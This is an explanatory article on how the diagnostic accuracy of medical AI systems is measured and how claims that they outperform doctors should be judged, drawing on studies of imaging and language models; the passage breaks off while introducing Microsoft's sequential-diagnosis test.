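# AI systems that diagnose as well as doctors: the evidence, their use as support tools, and whether the same arrangement works in finance

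## What a diagnostic system produces and how its accuracy is measured

An AI diagnostic system takes information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a written case history, and estimates how likely a disease is or which disease best explains the symptoms. In published comparisons, some systems match or beat specialists on narrow tasks. Even so, most hospitals use them as aids to a doctor, who sees the output, makes the decision and is responsible for it. Whether this arrangement is good, and whether a bank could run its lending the same way, depends first on what the systems produce and what people mean by calling that output accurate.

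In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that chose antibiotics for severe infections using if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. The surgeon Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds used Bayesian analysis to diagnose acute abdominal pain. Their program, which Horrocks, McCann and colleagues (1972) describe in *Computer-aided Diagnosis*, started from how common each disease was and revised that probability according to the patient's symptoms, using figures from real patients. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) replaced those figures with estimates from six clinicians in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, and performance dropped significantly, as Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999). Modern systems extend the Leeds approach by using an algorithm to work out the link between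 data and disease from past cases, without rules written by hand.

### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier takes in a picture, such as an X-ray, a photograph of the retina or an image of a tissue slide. It outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each condition it was trained to detect, and many classifiers also mark the suspicious region. Developers train the classifier on thousands of images labelled with the right answer, adjusting its internal numbers until its scores fit those answers. The answers may come from a biopsy, from later follow-up, or from doctors who looked at the same picture.

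Risk scores use data from the health record, including age, earlier diagnoses, drugs, blood results, and pulse and temperature over time. They give the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop it within a stated period. The systems that produce them are trained on past patients whose outcomes are already in the record. In *Development and evaluation of a clinical decision support system for early diagnosis*, Shahmoradi, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built neural networks for appendicitis this way, using the files of 181 patients at one hospital. They took the pathologist's examination of the removed appendix as the true answer. That examination is reliable, but it is available only for people who had the operation, so the data exclude patients whom the surgeons sent home.

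A language model takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. It can therefore answer questions about a disease without having been trained on labelled patients with that disease. The gallbladder system in *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, from 2026, is typical. It receives a description of the patient, with symptoms, laboratory results and imaging reports, and an instruction to apply a published guideline step by step. This instruction gives a learned model hand-written rules roughly like those in MYCIN. The system returns one of five lettered answers, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and its written reasoning. Many language models now also accept images, so they overlap with image classifiers.

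A score of 0.9 can mean different things depending on the system that produced it. The score is well calibrated if nine in ten patients who receive it have the disease. An image classifier's score may show only how patients rank, from least to most likely to have the disease, and a language model's stated confidence may itself be generated text. Someone has to compare either number with real outcomes before treating it as a probability.

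### From a score to a finding

To turn a score into a finding, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. Every patient then falls into one of four groups. People with the disease are either true positives, whom the system flags, or false negatives, whom it misses. Healthy people are either false positives, whom it flags by mistake, or true negatives. The common measures are all ratios of these counts:

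- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the disease.

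Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to mix up because both have the true positives in the numerator. A sensitivity of 80% means that the system detects 80% of the patients who have the disease, not that 80% of its positive results are right. A patient who has just received a positive result wants to know how often positive results are right, which is the positive predictive value.

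Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people for a cancer with a prevalence of 0.6%, using a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. Sixty of the 10,000 have the cancer. The system flags 48 of them (80%) and misses 12. It also wrongly flags about 149 (1.5%) of the 9,940 people who do not have the cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 149 | 197 |
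| Not flagged | 12 | 9,791 | 9,803 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The system therefore flags 197 people, of whom 48 have cancer, a positive predictive value of about 24%. Roughly three in four alarms are false, even though the system clears 98.5% of healthy people. This happens even when the system works as designed, because there are about 166 healthy people for every sick one, and a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are people with cancer.

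A larger share of the same system's flags is correct in a clinic where 6% of patients have the cancer, perhaps because family doctors refer only people with symptoms. Of 10,000 patients, 600 have the cancer, and the system finds 480 of them. It also wrongly flags 1.5% of the other 9,400, which is 141 people. About 77% of its flags are therefore correct.

Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula for any prevalence:

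Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Their example is a liver scan with a sensitivity of 0.895 and a specificity of 0.628. In the original study, three-quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver, and 88% of positive scans were correct. At a prevalence of one-quarter, that figure would fall to 45%. They also describe the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For the cancer system the ratio is about 53, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by about 53 in either setting. The odds rise from 1:166 to about 1:3 in the screening programme, and from about 1:16 to more than 3:1 in the clinic.

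This arithmetic holds sensitivity and specificity constant while prevalence changes, but in practice they tend to change too. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist of 30 items for reports of test accuracy, treats it as well established that both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A tumour that causes symptoms is probably larger and easier to see than one found in screening, so sensitivity at the clinic in the example might well be above 80%.

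The screening table also shows why overall accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, is a poor guide. The cancer system gives the right answer for 9,839 of the 10,000 people, or 98.4%. A program that never flagged anybody would score 99.4%. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review, calls for reporting the full table of four counts. Many of the studies it covers reported too few figures for the reviewers to reconstruct it.

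### Moving the threshold

The developer or the hospital can set the threshold anywhere. Lowering it catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. In the table below, the middle row shows the results for the system from the screening example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same system at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Healthy people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
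|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 95% | 54 | 6 | 497 | 10% |
| Middle | 80% | 98.5% | 48 | 12 | 149 | 24% |
| Higher | 60% | 99.7% | 36 | 24 | 30 | 55% |

Going from the middle setting to the lower one finds six more cancers and flags 348 more healthy people, or 58 false alarms for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to those 58 people, since an operation is far more serious than a second scan. Altman and Bland, in *Diagnostic tests 3* (1994), warn against simply minimising the number of errors, because a missed case and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. For cancer screening, they would accept many false positives, provided that a further test can rule them out.

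The choice of threshold can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If researchers try several thresholds on their test data and report the one that looks best, the published sensitivity and specificity will probably not hold up on new patients. Bossuyt and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say whether they fixed the threshold in advance. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on how to assess clinical AI, lists the choice of threshold among the details that diagnostic AI papers frequently leave out.

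### The ROC curve and the area under it

Researchers compare systems without choosing a single threshold by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method engineers developed in the 1950s for radar signals. The curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal, with one point for each possible threshold. A perfect test's curve follows the left and top edges of the plot, while the curve of a test no better than chance follows the diagonal.

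The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses the plot into one number. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that this area is the chance that a random diseased person gets a higher score than a random healthy one. For example, suppose three sick people score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy people score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs of one sick and one healthy person, the sick person has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Drawing the curve for these seven people and measuring the area beneath it gives the same result. Scores assigned at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

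The AUC is useful, but people rely on it too much. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC. It also doesn't account for prevalence, so a system with an AUC of 0.92 can still produce many false alarms in screening. And it averages over thresholds that no hospital would use. A system whose ROC curve lies entirely above another's is better, but if the curves cross, the system with the larger AUC may do worse at the threshold that matters.

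A very high AUC is a reason to examine the study before trusting the system. *WSES project on decision support systems based on artificial neural networks*, a 2021 review of emergency surgery, cites a neural network for appendicitis with an AUC of 0.998 on data from 801 patients, against 0.633 for the Alvarado score, a standard checklist. Diagnosis of the acute abdomen is seldom that accurate. It matters whether the developers tested the network on patients kept out of the training data, because a program can fit its training cases almost perfectly and still fail on the next patient. Reviewers of the lung-sound studies found that many papers specified no separate test set.

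### What counts as the truth

Calculating any of the figures so far requires knowing who has the disease. A study's reference standard is the evidence it takes as the true diagnosis. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. They reserve "gold standard" for a reference without errors, which is rare in medicine.

Some references are much stronger than others. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a 2026 review of systems that read electrical tracings of the heart, included studies that checked the system against ultrasound or angiography and studies that checked it against a clinician's reading of the tracing. The clinician's reading is a much weaker reference for diseases that another test could confirm. If the clinician cannot see a disease in the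 tracing, the patient is recorded as healthy, and a system that correctly detects the disease is marked as giving a false positive. A study that uses doctors' readings as the reference therefore cannot show that a system is better than doctors.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of AI for dental images, discusses a reference label with a sensitivity of only 0.27 against microscopic examination of the tissue, meaning it missed nearly three-quarters of the disease. The review also criticizes the reporting checklists for requiring only a description of the reference standard, so a study can comply in full even if its reference is just another reading of the same image. STARD 2015 includes an item on whether the people who set the reference had seen the system's result, but a doctor who has not seen it is still looking at the same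 image. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for AI, including items on dataset handling and bias, but the dental review finds the same gap in it.

Some questions have no single right answer to check against. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), MYCIN had to choose treatments for ten difficult cases of meningitis before anyone had identified the microbe. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They judged MYCIN's acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings (65%), against an average of 55.5% for five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, the best of whom got 50 of 80. These ratings measure agreement among experts.

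### Support tools and autonomous systems

The same software can be used as a support tool or as an autonomous system. A support tool gives its output to a clinician, who considers it and then makes the decision. An autonomous system acts without a clinician reviewing the case, for example by sending an all-clear letter or making a referral. The Leeds program was a support tool. According to Hasman, it outperformed even the most senior clinicians in its trial but never came into regular large-scale use. The desktop version took five minutes per patient, far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 a day.

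A diagnostic system's sensitivity and specificity are those of the final decision only when it acts alone. In the screening example, an autonomous system would send all 197 flagged people for further tests and tell the other 9,803, including the 12 with cancer, that they are clear. If the system were a support tool, a doctor might recognise most of the 149 false alarms, or might send those people for tests anyway. The doctor might also catch some of the 12 missed cancers, but only if the clinic has someone look at the unflagged cases as well. The software's own sensitivity and specificity can't show how accurate the final decisions would be, because those also depend on the doctor.

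## Judging a claim that a system reads medical images better than specialists

A claim that a system reads scans better than specialists usually rests on a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians and the system judge the same stored cases. The published figures may all be correct and still not describe specialists doing their normal job. Six questions, asked in this order, expose most of the problems:

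1. Who were the human readers?
2. Did they have the information they have at work?
3. What was the reference standard?
4. Did the researchers add extra cases of disease, or leave out awkward ones?
5. Did the test images come from hospitals outside the training data?
6. Did the researchers compare the system and the humans at the same sensitivity or the same specificity?

The questions about the human readers come first because the answers can quickly show that the claim is unsupported. If the system beat inexperienced readers, or good readers who lacked much of the patient information they normally have, even a high AUC does little to support the claim.

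### Who the system beat, and what they knew

A system looks better when it is compared with a less skilled panel. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, which covers skin cancer, includes a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which 95 people judged whether skin lesions were malignant. Their AUC averaged 0.695, but beginners with less than three years' experience averaged 0.655 and experts with more than ten years averaged 0.741. A system with an AUC of 0.72 would do better than the average participant but worse than the average expert.

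The number of specialists in the comparison matters too. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Godbole and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's mammography system with six radiologists. The system outperformed all six, with an AUC 11.5 percentage points above their average. The result is unlikely to be luck, but six radiologists are a small sample of a profession whose members vary a great deal.

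A comparison can also put doctors at a disadvantage by withholding information they would normally have. A dermatologist at work sees the patient and can ask how long a mole has been there. *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer* describes a study in which Haenssle and colleagues tested 58 dermatologists twice. With only a magnified image of each lesion, the dermatologists had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. With clinical information and further photographs, these rose to 88.9% and 75.7%. Only the gain in specificity was statistically significant, and it amounts to 44 fewer false alarms per 1,000 harmless lesions. The neural network in the study had a higher specificity than the dermatologists in both rounds, so the missing information explains only part of its lead, but a study that stopped after the first round would have exaggerated that lead.

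### What the study took as the truth

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) did most to start the current wave of comparisons, and its main weakness is its reference standard. The team trained a network on 128,175 retinal photographs to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer to a specialist. On 8,788 test images from American screening sites, the network reached an AUC of 0.991. At a threshold chosen to match the specificity of ophthalmologists, its sensitivity was 90.3% and its specificity 98.1%.

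The study took the majority vote of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the right answer for each image, and the same ophthalmologists supplied the human results on the paper's charts. This favours the humans, since each was scored against an answer that included their own vote. The network also had an advantage, because it had learned from grades given by the same kind of expert, and in part by the same people. The study shows that the network reproduces a panel's majority opinion about as well as the panel's members do, and it could not have shown more with doctors' readings as the reference. The panel was often split, and was unanimous on only 19.6% of the American images that the majority wanted to refer. Gulshan and colleagues warn that the network may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss, and they ask for a further test against a standard that does not come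 from the experts who helped to develop the network.

Biopsy is a stronger standard, but doctors decide which patients get one. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested commercial software on 252 men at six British sites, and counted men with a clear MRI scan and no biopsy as free of cancer. If the original radiologist overlooked a tumour in one of these men and the software spotted it, that was recorded as a false positive, as in the heart studies that relied on a clinician's reading of the tracing. The radiologists' AUC was 0.95 and the software's was 0.91, and the assumption that these men had no cancer could account for some of the gap. Most of the men with clear scans also had a reassuring blood result, which makes hidden cancers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

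The same paper calls the software non-inferior to the radiologists. In a non-inferiority test, researchers set a margin in advance and check whether the new method is worse by more than that. Here the margin was 10%, so the software could score lower than the radiologists and still pass, as it did.

### Which patients the test set contains

Researchers often add cases of disease to a test set because a true screening sample contains so few. This enrichment raises the prevalence and therefore the positive predictive value. It can also change how radiologists read, since those who realise that a third of the scans show cancer may flag more scans.

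*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* shows how much the case mix can distort a result. Of its 959 patients, 86.5% had clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer above the lowest grade, so calling every scan positive would have been 86.5% accurate. The radiologists' overall accuracy was 85.9% and the licensed software's was 84.0%.

McKinney and colleagues tested their system on American mammograms enriched with cancer cases and on a representative set of British ones. Compared with the original readings, the system cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points and false negatives by 9.4 points on the American set, but by only 1.2 and 2.7 points on the British set. Enrichment may not be the only cause of the difference, since the two countries organise screening differently and two people read each British mammogram. Still, a hospital should expect results closer to those from the representative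 set.

Leaving cases out can distort a result as much as adding them. Gulshan and colleagues did not enrich their test sets, and 7.8% of the gradable American images showed disease that needed referral. But they excluded 1,158 images that were too poor to grade fully. Screening programmes normally refer patients with such images. When the researchers included these images and counted them as referrals, the network's specificity at its more sensitive threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

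### Where the test images came from

A network may learn quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients along with the signs of disease. Its accuracy then drops at other hospitals, and only a test on images from elsewhere will reveal the problem. Gulshan's network passed such a test. It was trained on American and Indian photographs, and its AUC on a set from three French hospitals was 0.990, almost the same as on the American set.

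A system that does well on one external test may do worse on another. The prostate system in *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* had an AUC of 0.93 on pooled external tests and 0.83 on another public collection. If the abstract had given only the first figure, a hospital would not have known that its own results could be closer to the second.

In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) presented the best-known early system for classifying skin lesions. They built it from a collection of 129,450 images and tested it on images held back from the same collection. It sorted lesions into three broad groups with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for dermatologists. With nine groups, the figures were nearly equal, at 55.4% and 54.2%. The team did not release its images or try the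 network on a public test set, and *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* objects that nobody else could therefore reproduce or check the result.

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies of image-reading systems across medicine. Only 25 had tested the system on outside data, and only 14 of those had compared it with clinicians on the same cases. Across those 14, the systems had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% and specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the clinicians. The few better-designed studies of that period therefore supported a claim that the systems performed as well as clinicians.

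### Comparing at the same operating point

In the prostate study where 86.5% of patients had cancer, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, while the software had 91.3% and 37.2%. A press release could truthfully claim that either one did better by citing only sensitivity or only specificity. The figures differed because the software called fewer scans positive. The AUCs, 0.763 and 0.739, were too close to show that either was better at distinguishing patients with cancer from those without it.

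In a fair comparison, researchers set the system's threshold so that its specificity equals the specialists' and then compare sensitivities, or they match sensitivities and compare specificities. Choosing the threshold using the test cases overstates the system's performance, as it does in any accuracy study.

Averaging the radiologists' results can also make the system look better than it is. Suppose that one radiologist is cautious, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%, and an equally skilled colleague has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. They average 70% on both measures. But both could be on the same ROC curve, and because ROC curves bulge upwards, that curve could also pass through 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity. A system at that point would appear to beat the pair by five points on each measure, even though it was no better at telling sick patients from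 healthy ones. Researchers can avoid this by asking each radiologist for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and comparing AUCs, although radiologists do not normally work with such scores.

### Prostate and pancreatic cancer: the two large comparisons

Before 2024, most comparisons on prostate MRI used small groups of patients from one hospital, and *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer* found too little evidence to justify putting the systems into use. Two international studies have since answered many of the objections. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, tested a system that detects clinically significant prostate cancer. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) describes PANORAMA, a similarly designed study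 of the most common form of pancreatic cancer, using CT scans taken with contrast dye. Both teams fixed their statistical plans in advance and used tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up as the reference standard.

| | PI-CAI | PANORAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 62, from 20 countries | 68, from 12 countries |
| Median experience | 7 years | 9 years |
| Cases in the reader study | 400 | 391 |
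| Cases with the cancer | 133 (33%) | 144 (37%) |
| System's AUC (95% interval) | 0.91 (0.87–0.94) | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) |
| Radiologists' AUC (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) |

The intervals show how far each AUC might plausibly move with other patients and readers. They overlap slightly, but this doesn't invalidate the result, because the system and the radiologists judged the same patients. The relevant interval is the one for the difference between their AUCs, and in PI-CAI its lower end was 0.02, still in the system's favour.

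The PI-CAI system came from an open competition in which developers submitted 293 algorithms. The organisers retrained the best five on 9,207 examinations and averaged their outputs. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024) classed 46 of the 62 radiologists as experts by the number of scans they read. The experts' average AUC was 0.869 and the others' was 0.833, both below the system's 0.91. The radiologists also had images that the system lacked, taken after an injection of contrast dye, as well as the patient's age, prostate volume and blood result.

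At the same sensitivity as the radiologists, 89.4%, the system produced half as many false positives, about 56 instead of about 113 among the 267 men without significant cancer. Each false positive might lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The system also detected 20% fewer low-grade cancers, which is an advantage because most of them never need treatment.

The 62 radiologists worked without the patient's history or a colleague to ask, both of which were available to the radiologists who originally reported these scans in hospital. When Saha and colleagues compared the system with those original reports on 1,000 cases, the system no longer did better. At a sensitivity of 96.1%, its specificity was 68.9%, against 69.0% for the hospital readings. This is the most informative result in the study for anyone thinking of replacing a radiologist, but abstracts and news reports tend to put it second.

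The paper reports that this comparison did not confirm non-inferiority, even though the lower end of the interval for the difference in specificity was −0.04, within the permitted margin of −0.05. Sayyid and Klaassen (2024), in *PI-CAI Challenge*, a recorded discussion between two urologists, describe a rule that also required a test statistic above zero. The system's specificity was slightly lower than that of the hospital readings, which may be why it failed. The two urologists nevertheless call the system non-inferior, though nobody claims that it was superior.

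The comparison may have been biased in favour of the original radiologists. Doctors had used the radiologists' reports to decide whom to biopsy and where to put the needle, so a tumour that the radiologists overlooked was less likely to be recorded as cancer. Follow-up would catch some of these tumours later, but probably not all. The true gap between the system and routine practice could therefore be slightly more favourable to the system than the measured one.

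PI-CAI is also only partly an external test. The study drew on four centres, and the three Dutch ones supplied the training scans, so only the Norwegian hospital was new to the system. Sayyid and Klaassen add that 93.4% of the scans came from one manufacturer's machines and that the data did not record ethnicity.

PANORAMA was stronger on this check, since its system was trained on Dutch and American patients and the test included Swedish and Norwegian hospitals. It was weaker on the information given to radiologists. According to OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*, they had no clinical history or earlier scans, and there was no second comparison with hospital reports to show how much this reduced their accuracy. At the same specificity of 73.8%, the system missed 13 of the 144 cancers and the radiologists missed 21 on average. At the same sensitivity of 85.6%, the system raised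 48 false alarms and the radiologists raised 65.

More than a third of the PANORAMA patients had cancer, so about 72% of the system's flags at that last setting were right. If 1% of patients had the cancer, only about 4% of the flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. The result therefore supports using the system on patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease, but provides little evidence about screening everybody who has a scan.

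A Chinese-led project called PANDA comes closer to that wider use. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, from 2023, describes a system that finds pancreatic lesions on CT scans taken without contrast dye. On stored records of 20,530 consecutive patients, its specificity was 99.9% and its sensitivity 92.9%. It also beat the average radiologist by 34.1 percentage points in sensitivity for pancreatic cancer. But the radiologists were doing a task they don't do at work, because doctors had long thought it impossible to find this cancer without contrast and normally order a contrast scan when they suspect it. When the researchers compared the system with reports on contrast scans, they claimed only that it was non-inferior at telling common types of lesion apart. PANDA's lead over radiologists is best understood as evidence that plain scans hold information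 that people cannot see. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of the field, notes that neither PANDA nor PANORAMA shows that patients live longer.

### General-purpose models

The systems discussed so far each learned one task from thousands of labelled scans. General-purpose language models that accept images have had no such training, but a user can ask them what is wrong with any scan. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) tested several of these models and radiologists on fifty difficult cases. Qualified radiologists made the right diagnosis in 83% of cases, trainees in 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, in 30%.

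The same checks apply when specialists outperform the system. The study used cases chosen for their difficulty, so the scores do not predict accuracy on routine scans, where most findings are common and many scans are normal. The sample of 50 cases is also small. Developers have released several stronger generations of models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the 30% score describes the models of that summer, not current ones. The study does rule out inferring, as people did at the time, that chatbots could read scans because specialised systems had beaten radiologists.

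### One finding and the whole scan

There is strong evidence that AI systems outperform individual radiologists at two narrow tasks. One is finding clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI in men who already have a suspicious blood result or examination. The other is finding pancreatic cancer on contrast CT in a group where the disease is common. In both cases the radiologists worked without the patient's full history, and in prostate cancer the system did no better than ordinary hospital practice. For mammography, McKinney and colleagues make a good case that a system can beat a single reader, but the later MASAI trial tested radiologists working with AI rather than AI alone. For diabetic eye disease and skin cancer, the evidence from 2016 to 2019 suggests that systems perform roughly as well as specialists.

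Even when a system reliably outperforms specialists, the result may cover only one question about the scan. A radiologist checking an abdominal CT for pancreatic cancer is also expected to notice a kidney tumour, a clot or a broken vertebra. PANORAMA scored its system only on pancreatic cancer. According to OncoDaily, a review of five of the system's alerts on patients without pancreatic cancer found serious disease in all five, including a bile-duct cancer and a spread of colon cancer. The study had to count these alerts against the system as false positives. Gulshan and colleagues likewise warn that their network, trained to detect diabetic eye disease, may miss other eye conditions and cannot replace a full examination.

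A radiologist can still catch cases that a system misses, even when the system has the higher detection rate for that finding. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a system that detects 95% of lung nodules when radiologists detect 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the system misses 50 and the radiologist 100. They will not be the same nodules, because the system and the radiologist make different mistakes. If the radiologist would spot half of the 50 that the system misses, removing the radiologist means that 25 more nodules go undetected.

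Combining many narrow systems into one complete reader increases the number of false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs twenty systems on each scan, each looking for a different disease with a specificity of 98%. If their errors are independent, the chance that a healthy patient triggers no alarm is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one healthy patient in three would be flagged for something, and somebody would have to look at the scan and decide whether the finding mattered.

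## Judging a claim that a language model diagnoses better than doctors

A language model that diagnoses from text usually returns a ranked list of possible diseases, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Researchers count how often the true diagnosis comes first on the list, or appears anywhere on it, instead of setting a threshold and drawing an ROC curve. The same answers can therefore produce very different accuracy figures, depending on which count they use. The checks for image systems still apply, but with a written case it also matters who gathered the facts, because much of the skill in diagnosis lies in questioning and examining the patient, deciding which tests to order and choosing what to write down.

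Researchers test models on published case puzzles, on hospital records cut off at successive points in a visit, on simulated cases in which the model must request each fact, and on live patients. Each design tests only part of the work of diagnosis.

### Published case puzzles

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult real cases with their solutions, in a series called clinicopathological conferences. Developers have tried diagnostic programs on these cases since the 1950s. The model receives the whole case presentation at once and has to name the disease.

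Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave 143 of the cases to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The correct diagnosis came first in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%. The figure rises to 97.9% if very close or helpful suggestions also count. All three figures describe the same answers, so it is hard to judge one quoted alone without knowing what it counts.

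The model might have seen some of the published solutions during training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But those percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect from memorised answers.

The paper includes four more experiments on written cases, with doctors' scores from earlier studies of the same cases.

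| Cases | Measure | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases, told in stages | Write-ups with full marks for reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| 5 cases about what to do next | Median score | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median score | 97% | 74% |
| 5 primary care cases | Estimated probability of disease | Similar to GPT-4 | Much more varied |

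The model's lead is clear in the first two rows. For the six unpublished cases, the estimated lead was 20.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so it could be due to chance. For the teaching cases, the researchers mainly scored how well the model and the doctors set out their reasoning. They also counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss were on the first list, which matters more to a patient than a well-written explanation. The model did not do significantly better than the doctors on this count.

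Most of the hundreds of physicians in the abstract's baseline come from the last row, where 553 practitioners, including 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, estimated probabilities for five cases. The preprint had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), but the title in *Science* does not include "superhuman".

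Case puzzles don't test how well a model gathers information. Someone who knew the answer chose which details to include, and the journal picked the case because it was hard and instructive. All the patients have something wrong, so these puzzles can't measure how often a model would diagnose a serious disease in someone with a harmless complaint.

### Records cut off at successive moments

The sixth experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is the most relevant to hospital work. They randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and used each patient's record as it stood at three stages: at triage, after the emergency doctor's first assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 and two senior internal medicine doctors each proposed up to five diagnoses at each stage. Two other doctors scored the lists without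 knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always answered "can't tell".

| Share of lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right or nearly right for 51 patients, and the two doctors for 42 and 38. By admission, the model's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients, 62 to 60. The differences were significant only at the first two stages. Two doctors are also a very small sample, and the scorers gave the same grade only 54% of the time.

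The records were as messy as they are in practice. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, as saying, "We didn't preprocess the data at all". But the headline of Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) could mislead people, because the hospital had already treated these patients and the two doctors never met them. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, even if nobody has written it down.

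Naming the disease is only part of what emergency staff do. At triage, they mainly decide how urgently a patient needs attention. Later, they mainly decide whether to admit the patient and what to do straight away. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a proof of concept. Because the experiment's last stage was admission, the sample presumably left out patients whom doctors sent home.

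Cutting off a record at the right moment can be difficult. Many test sets draw on the discharge summary, which a doctor writes once the diagnosis is known. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measures how much this helps models on 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. Four models chose among 50 groups of diseases. They were right 25.4% of the time with information from triage and the patient's earlier history, 39.7% with a summary of the kind benchmarks use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

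Deleting the names of diseases did not close the gap. The summaries still contained clues such as "melena", black stools caused by bleeding in the gut. Some of these details might have come up at the bedside anyway, but MIMIC-IV has no record of what the patient told the doctor on arrival, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They tested small models that run on local computers, so the low scores don't show what the best current models can do. The same summaries would also help doctors, so hindsight doesn't necessarily favour the model in a comparison. But a model that scores 80% on such a test may score lower on patients who have just arrived.

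### Cases in which the reader must request each fact

A third design makes the model decide what to find out. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is the best-known system tested this way. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that work as follows:

1. The system receives two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 52-year-old man has a fever and is struggling to get enough oxygen.
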